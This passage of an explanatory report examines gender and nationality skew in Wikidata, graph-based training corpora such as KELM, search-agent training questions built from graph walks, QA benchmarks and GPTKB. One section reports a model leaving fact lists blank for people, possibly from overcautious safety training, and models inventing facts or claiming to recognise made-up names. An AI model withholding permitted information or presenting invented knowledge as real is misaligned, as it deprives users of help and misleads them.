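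Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, counted the people in KELM and in Wikidata by recorded gender. The third row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| | Wikidata, October 2022 | KELM |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,211,951 | 1,811,976 |
| Women's share of all people | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Women's share of people with a stated gender | 24.5% | 18.9% |
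| People with no stated gender | 20.4% | 0.1% |

Kraft and Soulier conclude that women are about 20% of the people in both Wikidata and KELM. Among people with a stated gender, however, KELM is clearly more skewed. Some of the difference is probably because KELM comes from an older copy of Wikidata, where Zhang and Terveen found that women's share was below 22% in 2019. KELM also covers only about 6 million entities, a small part of Wikidata. The selection may have favoured people with English Wikipedia articles, since KELM's share of women is close to English Wikipedia's 19% or 20%.

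#### Whether a model learns the facts

Agarwal and colleagues tested KELM with REALM, a model that searches a collection of documents both in training and when it answers. REALM correctly answered 38.8% of a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia alone, 41.5% with Wikipedia and KELM, and 22.6% with KELM alone. The researchers did not test whether a model could memorise KELM.

Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) tested memorisation directly in *SKILL*. They trained T5 further on an equal mix of web text and Wikidata facts, with the facts written either as bare triples or as KELM sentences. They gave a control model only the web text. The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest version (11 billion parameters) answered exactly right.

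| Test | Original T5 | Web text only | Web text and triples | Web text and KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| WikiHop | 24.8 | 22.2 | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| Natural Questions | 32.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 32.6 |

Wikidata contains the answers to most questions in FreebaseQA and WikiHop, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions have no such connection to it. Moiseev and colleagues found improvements where Wikidata had the answers and no significant improvement on the full versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The effect was much larger with a small graph of films, which a model could memorise completely. In that case, accuracy on questions that needed a single fact rose from 24.5% to 71.5%.

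If training on a graph helps mainly with facts in that graph, a graph with more facts about men will help more with questions about men. This is an inference, because Moiseev and colleagues did not compare groups. But their control had the same kind of web text, so their study is better evidence than most that the graph itself changes what a model can answer. They also warn that it is poorly understood whether converting triples into sentences adds to the selection biases already in the graph.

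### Which methods are still in use

KEPLER and CoLAKE are now mainly of historical interest. Both build on the small version of RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters and cannot hold a conversation. Developers who want a current chatbot to use Wikidata can have it look up facts when it answers. This also avoids retraining the model whenever an editor changes a record.

Converting statements into text has lasted better. Wikimedia Deutschland's search service converts every record it covers, and developers generate training tasks for search agents from graphs. It is unclear whether any current model uses KELM. Search Engine Journal reported in an undated article on the method that Google had not said whether it used KELM. The leading developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders cannot check.

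Language models also absorb many of a graph's facts from ordinary web text. *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that models reproduce information from Wikidata and DBpedia more accurately for popular entities, and attributes this to how often those entities are mentioned on the web. Adding a graph to training should therefore matter most for obscure entities. KEPLER's results slightly support this. In a test of recognising relations in sentences, it beat a model trained on the same text without the graph by 0.6 points for the rarest fifth of entities and by 0.1 to 0.4 points for the others. The comparison covered only entities in Wikipedia, so it doesn't show what happens for people missing from both Wikipedia and the graph.

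### Kraft and Soulier's experiment

Kraft and Soulier compared the published versions of RoBERTa, KEPLER and CoLAKE without training them further. They measured whether the models' predictions favored stereotypes and whether the predictions were more accurate for facts about men than for facts about women.

#### Stereotypes

The researchers used three existing tests of bias. SEAT measures how strongly a model associates groups of people with particular attributes, and 0 means no association. CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one, so the ideal is 50. StereoSet offers a choice of words to complete sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", where "soft" is the stereotype, "determined" is the opposite and "fish" is irrelevant. Its score is higher when a model avoids both stereotypes and nonsense, and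 the ideal is 100.

| Test | Category | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (ideal 0) | Average | 0.458 | 0.684 | 0.334 |
| | Gender | 0.940 | 0.789 | 0.329 |
| | Race | 0.307 | 0.374 | 0.340 |
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Average | 58.65 | 58.17 | 58.50 |
| | Gender | 60.15 | 59.39 | 54.41 |
| | Race | 63.57 | 64.92 | 64.53 |
| StereoSet (ideal 100) | Overall | 67.11 | 65.50 | 66.45 |
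| | Gender | 60.48 | 68.63 | 70.43 |
| | Race | 68.93 | 63.96 | 65.09 |

Kraft and Soulier describe the results as inconsistent and conclude that adding knowledge does not solve the problem of bias. Average scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet hardly changed, which supports their conclusion. The results by category are more consistent than the averages suggest. Both knowledge-enhanced models did better than RoBERTa on gender in all three tests and worse on race in all three.

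Some of these differences are under one point, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the pattern could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the graph may not be the cause, because KEPLER and CoLAKE also received extra training on Wikipedia text. Wang, Gao and colleagues had trained a control model on KEPLER's text without the graph, but Kraft and Soulier compared KEPLER only with the original RoBERTa.

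#### Facts about women and men

For the factual test, Kraft and Soulier used T-REx, a collection of Wikidata statements turned into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They kept the statements about people and looked up each person's gender in Wikidata. Ten relations remained, including birthplace, citizenship, occupation, employer and position on a sports team. For each relation, they calculated how often the model's first choice was right, then averaged the ten results.

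| Model | Correct for women | Correct for men | Gap in points | Women's accuracy divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 12.71% | 19.36% | 6.65 | 0.66 |
| KEPLER | 13.08% | 18.81% | 5.73 | 0.70 |
| CoLAKE | 13.76% | 21.01% | 7.25 | 0.65 |

The ratios in the last column come from the averages. Kraft and Soulier instead calculate a ratio for each relation and average those, which gives 0.41, 0.55 and 0.44. Their method weights all relations equally, even those the models almost always get wrong, so a few correct answers on one of those relations can change the figures considerably.

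RoBERTa already did better on men than on women without added graph facts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Wikidata created the gap, but it does show that adding graph facts did not remove it. CoLAKE improved by about 8% for both women and men, so the gap widened in points while the ratio stayed almost the same. KEPLER narrowed the gap slightly, partly because it did worse on men.

Neither KEPLER nor CoLAKE had learned much from the graph, so a large change in the gap was unlikely. Kraft and Soulier measured overall accuracy on T-REx at 22.0% for RoBERTa, 23.8% for KEPLER and 24.2% for CoLAKE. Wang, Gao and colleagues had found 24.7% for RoBERTa, 23.2% for a control trained on the same additional text as KEPLER but without the graph, and 24.6% for KEPLER. In their results, the graph raised accuracy by 1.4 points, about as much as the additional text had lowered it.

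The questions about men may also have been easier. Suppose a model answers "politician" whenever asked for an occupation, and 30% of the men in the test are politicians but only 15% of the women. It would score 30% for men and 15% for women without having learned anything about them. Averaging across relations does not correct for this. A fairer comparison would match women and men who have the same correct answers and are about equally well known. Researchers could also put made-up names in the sentences to see how much of the score comes from guessing.

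Every question came from a Wikidata statement, so the test included only people with a Wikidata record. The experiment could not show how the models treat people who are missing from Wikidata, and those omissions account for most of the gender skew in the professions that Zhang and Terveen studied.

Kraft and Soulier call their analysis preliminary and acknowledge that they tested few models, none of them recent. A university group could run a stronger experiment by retraining CoLAKE on a graph with equal numbers of women and men, since Sun and colleagues trained the model in 38 hours on eight graphics processors. If the training text stayed the same, any change in the gap would come from the graph or from random variation between runs, and a few repeat runs would show how large that variation is.

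### Commonsense graphs

Kraft and Soulier knew of only one other study of knowledge enhancement and bias, *Where does bias in common sense knowledge models come from* (2022). In it, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues trained three language models on two graphs of everyday knowledge, ConceptNet and a commonsense version of Wikidata. The models learned to complete statements such as ("gentleman", "is capable of", ...). Other programs then rated whether the completions portrayed people positively or negatively.

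According to Kraft and Soulier's summary, a small T5 model trained on ConceptNet gave unusually negative portrayals of Colombians, Afghans and Indians, among others. It portrayed teachers, doctors and professors more positively than prosecutors. Bias was greater with the larger of the two graphs compared, but size may not be the only reason, because the graphs also follow different principles in what they record and how.

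The bias likely comes from the content of the statements. *‘That’s Just Common Sense’*, a university news article by Gruet (2022), reports that University of Southern California researchers found bias in up to 38.6% of the "facts" in two databases of this kind. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021) found harmful generalisations about many groups in ConceptNet and in models that used it. Removing the harmful statements reduced the bias but also made the models less accurate.

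These findings provide little evidence about coverage skew. The subject of a commonsense statement is a type of person, such as "lawyer" or "Afghan", so no individual is missing from the graph in the way that Earl S. Bell was missing from Wikidata. Expanding a commonsense graph can add stereotypes for a model to learn, whereas expanding Wikidata might only add more individuals, such as microbiologists. The findings are therefore not a reason to avoid adding people to an encyclopedic graph.

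### The claim that graph training reduces bias

Some researchers expect graph facts to make models fairer. In a blog post about their KELM corpus, Shakeri and Agarwal (2021) describe knowledge graphs as "factual in nature" because they draw on more trusted sources and because filters and human editors remove inappropriate content. They expect models that use these graphs to be more accurate and less toxic. The KELM paper claims the same two benefits, but its experiments measured only accuracy. Even if KELM does reduce toxicity, four in five of the people in its sentences could be men, however correct and polite those sentences are.

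Kumar, Kumar and Shalini (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training*, go further and report measured reductions in bias. They say that they fine-tuned GPT-4 with information from knowledge graphs and tested it on three datasets, although they report results for only two. Bias in Bios contains short biographies for predicting occupations, and COMPAS contains records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The paper reports these changes:

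- On Bias in Bios, demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a positive prediction to each group, rose by 15%, and accuracy rose by 5%.
- On COMPAS, equal opportunity, which compares groups among the people who should get a positive prediction, rose by 10%, and "racial bias" fell by 7%.

These figures are weak evidence. The paper does not name the graph or give the number of examples tested. Its abstract lists Gender Shades and FairFace among the datasets, but its methods section lists CelebA and COMPAS instead. The paper also tests the graph only alongside two other techniques for reducing bias, adversarial training and examples with the demographic details changed, so either technique could have produced all of the improvement.

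It is also hard to see how Kumar and colleagues could have joined vectors from the graph to GPT-4's internal vectors, as they describe, because OpenAI does not make those vectors available to outside developers. To support the claim that a demographically balanced graph can steer a language model away from stereotypes, they cite the paper on RotatE, a link prediction method unrelated to stereotypes.

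A deliberately balanced graph might still reduce a model's bias, but Kumar and colleagues warn that an incomplete or biased one could add to it. For now, the gender scores in Kraft and Soulier's stereotype tests support the optimistic view better than Kumar and colleagues' paper does, even though those tests lacked a proper control.

### The argument about the word "knowledge"

Kraft and Soulier used their experiment to support a broader argument that calling data "knowledge" gives it unearned authority and makes its gaps harder to notice.

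Kraft and Soulier begin with a traditional view in Western philosophy, in which knowledge does not depend on who holds it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this standpoint "the view from nowhere". Feminist and social philosophers reply that people learn most of what they know from others, so social power affects whose accounts become accepted knowledge. Kraft and Soulier believe that many AI engineers still hold the traditional view. They cite Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who observed a group of engineers for a study published in 1993, and Alison Adam, who in 2000 criticised the commonsense database Cyc for allowing only one view of the world.

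The main examples given of this problem are Wikidata and Wikipedia. In a 2023 survey, 82% of active editors had some education beyond secondary school. Editors who are women or LGBTQIA+ have reported harassment and death threats, and other editors are more likely to undo women's contributions than men's. The founders of Equalpedia, a German project, raised public money to add information about women and LGBTQIA+ people to Wikipedia. After repeated conflicts over their edits, they built a separate site.

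Kraft and Soulier interpret this through the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. This can happen when prejudice leads others to disbelieve someone, or when a society lacks the concepts people need to describe their experience, as was the case for women before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Kraft and Soulier argue that editors' disbelief contributes to gaps in the graph, and that training then builds those gaps into language models.

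The evidence about engineers is the weakest part of the argument because it comes from two studies, from 1993 and 2000, that cannot show what engineers think today. Kraft and Soulier say that newer research is needed. The criticism of Cyc also applies less well to Wikidata, which allows conflicting statements and lets editors cite a source for each. However, training can discard these safeguards. For example, the triples KEPLER learns from do not record who made a claim or who disputes it.

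Reviewers can remove false statements from a graph, but they cannot tell who is missing unless they compare the graph with another source. A developer who relies on the graph's accuracy could easily overlook this limitation. However, the usual alternative to a graph is web text, which also has gaps. Kraft and Soulier did not compare the share of women in Wikidata with their share in RoBERTa's original training text, so adding the graph may have made the combined training data either more or less balanced.

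Kraft and Soulier recommend that graph projects document who contributed the data and seek criticism from people outside the community. They also want more contributors from underrepresented groups, but argue that communities that have historically been exploited should be free to refuse. Basic documentation would take little work for a corpus such as KELM. Kraft and Soulier's count of the people in KELM by gender fits in one small table, and the corpus's developers could have published a similar table, with citizenship and birthplace added, when they released the data.

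## Training tasks and test questions generated from graphs

Developers also use knowledge graphs to write questions. Some train search agents, which are language models that run a series of searches, basing each one on earlier results. Others test a model's factual knowledge. Neither kind of question can be about a person who has no record in the graph.

### How developers make training questions

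Search agents learn from hard questions with known answers. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of 1,266 such questions, includes one about a football match that the agent must identify from details such as its Brazilian referee and four yellow cards. Nathawani writes in *Search Agent SFT Data* that it takes 15 to 30 minutes to write one training example of this kind by hand, including every search. A graph makes this much faster because it already contains the answer. Following a longer path through the graph produces a harder question.

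Nathawani, a researcher at NVIDIA, illustrates the process with a path that starts at the company itself:

1. A program walks through Wikidata from one entity to the next. It goes from NVIDIA to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then to Oregon State University, where he studied, to Benton County, where the university stands, and to the county's namesake, Thomas Hart Benton.
2. A language model turns the path into a question that does not name the entities in between.
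3. The model rewrites the question to make it shorter and vaguer. The final version asks for the nickname of the 19th-century senator whose name the county bears (the answer is "Old Bullion").
4. Filters remove questions that make no sense or give away the answer.
5. Another model tries to answer the remaining questions with live web searches. The developers keep the good attempts and train their own model to imitate them.

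*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes the software NVIDIA used to turn 50,000 graph paths into 24,000 valid questions and about 7,000 usable records of complete searches. It reports that NVIDIA used these records in training Nemotron 3 Super, one of its language models. The model's BrowseComp score rose from 0% to 31.28%, although other training data contributed to the gain.

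It is unclear how many of the 7,000 records end in the right answer. Nathawani describes choosing the shortest correct attempt at each question, but 7,000 is also roughly the number of attempts that ran to completion (6,974). In a sample of 657 unfiltered attempts, only 181 matched the answer in Wikidata.

Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, generated questions from longer walks of five to nine steps through two other sources, KILT (based on Wikipedia) and AMiner (a database of researchers and their papers). They tested each question four times on GPT-4o with a search tool and discarded any that it answered correctly even once, which left 3,250 questions. They trained their own model to imitate 858 successful searches by Claude, then used reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each question and a reward for correct answers. The model's score on BrowseComp rose from 1.3% before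 this training to 15.3%. Z.AI used the data in its GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 models.

The project behind *Wikidata Search Traces* builds questions by starting from the answer. In one example, the answer is a race held at the Circuit de Monaco in the 1986 Formula One season. A program replaces "Circuit de Monaco" with clues about the circuit, then replaces the names in other clues in the same way. After each change, it checks against a frozen copy of Wikidata that only one race still fits and that removing any new clue would make another race fit too. The project released 10,235 records of successful searches, of which 672 are for multi-step questions and the rest are for simple questions about a named entity.

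### Where skew can enter

#### The starting entities

If a program picks people at random from the graph as starting points for its walks, the share of walks that start from women will be about the same as women's share of the records of people, and no walk will start from a person without a record. Some projects narrow the choice further. *Wikidata Search Traces* uses only entities with a page on Wikipedia or a sister project. *GraphWalker* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took its starting entities from CWQ, an existing set of questions about Freebase, so its 15,000 training examples could inherit any skew in who those questions are about.

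Nathawani describes Wikidata as a source of "infinite seed diversity". Its supply of paths is practically endless, but those paths can still lead mostly to entries about European men.

#### The walk

Well-connected entities get more visits. Suppose a graph is simple and undirected, meaning that links have no direction and no two entities share more than one, and that every entity can be reached from every other. A long random walk crosses every link equally often in each direction, so an entity with ten links gets ten times as many visits as an entity with one. If *w* is women's share of the people in the graph, and *k* is their average number of links divided by men's, then

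women's share of visits to people = *wk* / (*wk* + 1 − *w*)

As an invented example, take women's share as 28.7%, the figure Kronk found among people with a stated gender, and suppose women have 0.8 times as many links as men on average:

(0.287 × 0.8) / (0.287 × 0.8 + 0.713) = 24.4%

The walk has reduced women's share by about four percentage points. The real effect may be smaller, because in the five professions that Zhang and Terveen studied, women's records had only 7% fewer statements than men's, which would give women a share of 27.2%. Nationality could have a larger effect. By Ma and Zhang's count, Wikidata has 61 Germans for every Vietnamese person, and the Germans' records have 1.6 times as many statements. If visits were proportional to statements, Germans would get 98 visits for each visit to a Vietnamese person. These figures are rough because many statements hold a date or a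 number rather than a link to another entity.

The walks developers use also differ from the mathematical one. Wikidata's links have a direction, and a walk of four to eight steps is so short that where it ends still depends on where it began. In DeepDive, a language model chooses each step from the available entities, and it might favour familiar names.

#### The filters

A preference for obscure entities could instead raise women's share. Lu and colleagues limited their walks to entities with four to eight outgoing links, because very popular entities make the answer too easy to guess and walks can get stuck at poorly connected ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the upper limit excludes 40% of men and 25% of women. Women's share of the remaining people then rises from 28.7% to 33.5%. But if the lower limit excludes another 10% of the original men and 25% of the original women,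 half of each group is left and women's share returns to 28.7%. The result depends on how many people in each group fall outside each limit, which nobody seems to have counted.

Discarding the questions that GPT-4o could answer probably also favours obscure people. *Wikidata Search Traces* deliberately draws its starting entities from popular, moderately known and rare ones, and reserves a share for entities described only in Arabic, Russian or Chinese. Sparse records still made questions harder to build. In a trial with 100 starting entities, the project compared entities that led to a full question with those that did not, and the successful entity had more outgoing links in 72% of pairs.

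#### The check for an answer

When developers keep only an agent's successful web searches, they lose questions about people with little written about them online. Suppose women are 24.4% of the people in the questions, and the agent succeeds on 30% of the questions about men but 24% of those about women. Women would then be 20.5% of the people in the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect without deleting any questions, because a model learns little about how to find an answer from a question it gets wrong 16 times out of 16.

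When people are missing from a graph, a correct answer can be marked wrong. Suppose two microbiologists taught at a certain university and won a certain prize, but only one has a record in the graph. A question asking for such a microbiologist will have one accepted answer, so an agent that finds the other person on the web gets no credit. Nathawani acknowledges that some questions have several valid answers and that others are out of date. One outdated question asked for the country of U.S. Steel's owner. The model answered "Japan", which is correct because Nippon Steel bought the company, but the answer taken from Wikidata was still "United States".

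*Wikidata Search Traces* avoids such conflicts by having its agents search the same frozen graph used to generate the questions, and that graph would not include the second microbiologist.

### Whether the skew affects search agents

None of these four projects appears to report the gender or nationality of the people in its training data. Developers could easily tally these, since each entity in a path has an identifier and Wikidata often states a person's gender and citizenship. NVIDIA's software could also control the mix. Greco and colleagues note that the choice of starting material "determines what generation will amplify" and recommend checking the results when filters may distort them. They describe sampling science questions by topic so that common subjects do not dominate, but they do not describe doing the same for people in the search data.

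This route from a skewed graph to a skewed AI system is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Even if the training data contained few women, the agent might search equally well for everyone. Developers use these questions to teach a method, such as breaking a question into parts and checking a result against a second source, which may work regardless of whose names appeared in training.

Some evidence suggests that search skills transfer to new material. Lu and colleagues' model improved from 14.5% to 29.7% on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, although its graph-based training questions were apparently in English. GraphWalker learned from questions about one set of Freebase facts and did well on other sets. Without the examples from random walks, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.9% on one unfamiliar test and from 63.5% to 55.3% on another. Neither project compared accuracy for different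 groups of people.

Some search skills might not transfer from one group of people to another. An agent that has rarely searched for women may not learn to look for a scientist's work under both her birth name and her married name, and one that has rarely searched for Vietnamese people may not learn to tell apart the many who share a surname. These agents also practise almost entirely on questions that have an answer. *Wikidata Search Traces* acknowledges that its data has no examples that teach a model to report that there is no answer or that several are valid. An agent trained this way may be more likely to name the wrong person when asked about someone who is barely mentioned online.

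Researchers could test whether the graph's skew contributes to the gap between groups by training two copies of a model on equally difficult questions, one set with the graph's usual mix of people and the other with a balanced mix. They would then ask both copies about women and men, or Germans and Vietnamese people, with similar amounts of information online. If the gap were smaller for the copy trained on the balanced set, the graph's skew would have caused part of it.

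### Who test questions are about

In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) studied the people in four well-known English sets of test questions: Natural Questions (Google searches), QB (academic quiz competitions), SQuAD (Wikipedia articles) and TriviaQA (trivia quizzes). They used software to identify the people in each question, its answer or its source article, then looked up their details in Wikidata. The table gives percentages of the questions about people in each training set. A question can involve both women and men.

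| Question set | Women | Men | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.5 | 75.7 | 59.6 | 15.8 |
| TriviaQA | 20.5 | 83.8 | 31.3 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 13.4 | 87.8 | 32.7 | 19.7 |
| QB | 10.3 | 91.8 | 29.7 | 17.9 |

Natural Questions has the most women largely because so many people search for actors, singers and athletes. SQuAD's evaluation set is even more skewed than its training set, with women in only 5.2% of the questions about people, or roughly 60.

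Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined 20 datasets and the papers behind 30 popular tests. They found large gender gaps in all the tests based on Wikipedia, but their paper shows the proportions only in a chart. The United States was the most common country in two sets of yes-or-no questions, with 56% of the place names in BoolQ and 31% in StrategyQA. In CommonsenseQA, which has questions about everyday life, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". None of the 30 papers listed better representation of social groups as a reason for creating the test.

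Some of the study's findings on occupations are less reliable. Kraft and colleagues report that men in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are often athletes, while women are often entertainers. These characters are mostly invented, and the entity-linking program probably matched their first names to famous people. The result may therefore reflect who is famous rather than what the problems contain.

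Counts by country show a similar skew. Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Dataset Geography*, linked the entities in four question sets to countries. The size of a country's economy was a better predictor of how often it appeared than its population was. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Only 362 of these (8.4%) concern the Global South, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. A model's SimpleQA accuracy on the Global South would therefore depend heavily on how many of these dates it gets right. Zahra and colleagues traced all 117 questions to a single contributor.

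Most of these tests do not come from a knowledge graph. People wrote the questions or typed them into Google, and the skew would exist without Wikidata. Wikidata's influence is clearer in mLAMA and X-FACTR, which test what models have memorised and were built from Wikidata facts. Faisal and colleagues found both biased towards Western countries, but considered X-FACTR more useful to speakers of other languages because it takes separate facts for each language.

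Gaps in Wikidata also affect these counts, because researchers use it to look up people's gender and nationality. The counts leave out people who have no Wikidata record, so the question sets may be slightly more balanced than the figures suggest. However, question writers who start from Wikipedia seldom choose such people.

### How a skewed test can hide a gap

If a test has few questions about a group, those questions have little effect on the overall score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about men and 100 are about women. One model answers 90% of the questions about men correctly and 60% of those about women, for an overall score of 87.0%. Another gets 88% and 80%, for a score of 87.2%. The overall scores are almost equal, but the second model is 20 points more accurate on questions about women. With equal numbers of questions, the models would score 75% and 84%. The original test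 also gives developers little reason to improve accuracy on questions about women, since a ten-point improvement there adds only one point to the overall score, while the same improvement on questions about men adds nine.

Reporting accuracy separately for women and men solves this problem but can create another if the questions about them cover different subjects. In this invented example, the model does worse on women in both fields but better on women overall:

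| | Questions about men | Correct | Questions about women | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainers | 300 | 95% | 90 | 90% |
| Scientists | 600 | 70% | 10 | 50% |
| Total | 900 | 78% | 100 | 86% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the women are entertainers, and the model answers questions about entertainers more accurately. Gor and colleagues found little evidence that accuracy depends on gender or nationality, but they warn that the same effect could mask a difference in their data. They could conclude little about female scientists because so few appeared in the questions. In the table, the model answers five of the ten questions about female scientists correctly, which is consistent with a true accuracy from about 19% to 81%.

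A test generated from a graph leaves out people without records, even if its results are broken down by both gender and profession. Suppose a graph has records for 80% of the men who belong in it and 50% of the women. A model correctly answers 90% of questions about people with records and 20% about people without them, perhaps because little has been written about them. A test generated from the graph would show 90% accuracy for both men and women. Across everyone who belongs in the graph, the model's accuracy would be 76% for men and 55% for women.

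Developers can address the first two problems by generating equal numbers of questions about women and men in each profession, if the graph has enough of both. To measure accuracy on people who have no record in the graph, developers need names and facts from another source.

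## What language models and AI search tools know about under-covered groups

A chatbot's information about a person may come from web text, Wikidata or a search it ran just before answering. If the chatbot does worse on one group of people than another, its answers alone can show the difference but not which source is responsible. Evidence of such differences in current systems is much stronger for obscure subjects than for women or any nationality.

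### How often the training text mentions someone

The standard explanation for why models fail on obscure subjects is that their training text contains little about those subjects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on models with public training text. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, the largest model they tested, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

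People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell, and it fell most for questions that had many relevant documents to remove. Few studies of skew have evidence this direct, because few change the source and then check whether the answers change.

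Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, which now looks far too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as recalled if, without the passage, the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with pages ranked by views.

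| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the rates shows that the model could recall about 60% of the facts from obscure pages and 84% of those from popular ones. When it reasoned first, it could recall 79% and 95%. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from failing to find stored facts, a problem developers can reduce without adding data. But every fact came from a Wikipedia page, so the test left out people without one.

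Longer answers also tend to be less well supported when their subjects are obscure. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 and two small models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about the most popular subjects and 50% to 63% about the least popular. Some unsupported claims may be true, because obscure subjects have short Wikipedia pages. When the researchers checked against additional pages, the gap narrowed but did not close.

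Braslavski and colleagues found no consistent pattern by continent. GPT-5 was more accurate about African rivers (55%) than European ones (45%), possibly because the European sample included more minor rivers. They suggest that differences may be clearer between individual countries. They also cite a 2024 study by Shafayat and colleagues, which found that models wrote more accurately about people from the Western world, whatever language the models used.

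Even the strongest models often give incomplete lists. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. The three best models almost always gave at least one correct answer, but they gave all the correct answers only about half the time. A user who asks for microbiologists from a certain country could therefore get a list in which every name is correct but many are missing.

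### Ignorance, caution and invention

A model may also say little about someone because its developer trained it to be cautious. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they had about a subject. In a comparison of ten types of subject, with 100 examples of each, all three models tested did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, but for at most 16 of any other type.

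GPT-5.4 probably had some information about most of those 32, since everyone in the test had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to discuss people. The number of blanks also varied with reasoning effort. In a separate test on 500 subjects of all types, Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 blank at low effort and 15 at high effort.

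If a model is more cautious about lesser-known people, and one group has more of them, the model's answers will understate how much information it has about that group, which complicates comparisons with other groups. The test did not compare people by gender or nationality, so it cannot show whether this happens.

Models also invent facts. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that do not exist, GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports a similar problem with people. Three recent models recognised nearly all the public figures in the test and gave the right gender more than 99.9% of the time. But two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also reported recognising a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. A confident answer about someone like Earl S. Bell is therefore weak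 evidence that a model has information about that person.

### What GPT-4.1 stated about 1.2 million people

Most tests cover only the people their designers thought to include. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed a dataset that avoids this problem. GPTKB v1.5 is a knowledge graph made entirely of statements from GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Its creators built it in four steps:

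1. Ask the model for all the facts it has about one subject, written as triples.
2. Pick out the names of new people, places and things in the answer.
3. Ask the same question about each of those, and keep going.
4. Merge relations and categories that mean nearly the same thing.

This produced about 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities, of which 1.2 million are people.

#### Why the gender ratio is hard to interpret

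GPTKB has about 196,000 statements that someone is female and 168,000 that someone is male, or 1.16 women for every man. Ghosh and colleagues compare this with a ratio of about 0.2 in Wikidata and attribute the difference to deliberate efforts to reduce gender bias in the model. The Wikidata figure looks too low, because Kronk found that 28.71% of people with a stated gender in Wikidata were women and 71.27% were men, a ratio of 0.40. The 0.2 may be women's share of all the people in Wikidata, which is close to 20%. Even with Kronk's figures, the ratio in GPTKB is nearly three times the ratio in Wikidata.

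The larger problem is that GPTKB states a gender for only about 22% of people. The prompt asked for every fact about a subject but did not mention gender, so the model gave it only when it chose to. The ratio therefore depends on two things:

stated ratio = actual ratio × (share of women with a stated gender / share of men with a stated gender)

If the people in GPTKB had the same mix of women and men as Kronk's Wikidata sample, the model would produce a ratio of about 1.16 by stating the gender of roughly 41% of the women and 14% of the men. That would happen if it treated being a woman as worth mentioning and being a man as the default.

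The results for politicians suggest that something like this happened. GPTKB has 3.12 women for every man among politicians with a stated gender, which cannot be close to the true ratio. Ghosh and colleagues note that the model seems to mention gender mainly when it is relevant to why someone is notable. The ratio also varies between categories that should mean the same thing, from 1.31 for entities labelled "person" to 0.88 for those labelled "human", and the overall figure includes fictional characters.

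When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it knew more men or women, it said more men. They marked this answer as false because of the 1.16 ratio, but it could well be true. A better test would be to take a random sample of the 1.2 million people and check each person's gender in other sources.

#### Nationality

GPTKB is skewed much more towards the United States than Wikidata is. The table compares the four nationalities for which Ghosh et al. and Kronk both report figures.

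| Nationality | Share in GPTKB | Share of citizenship statements in Wikidata | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
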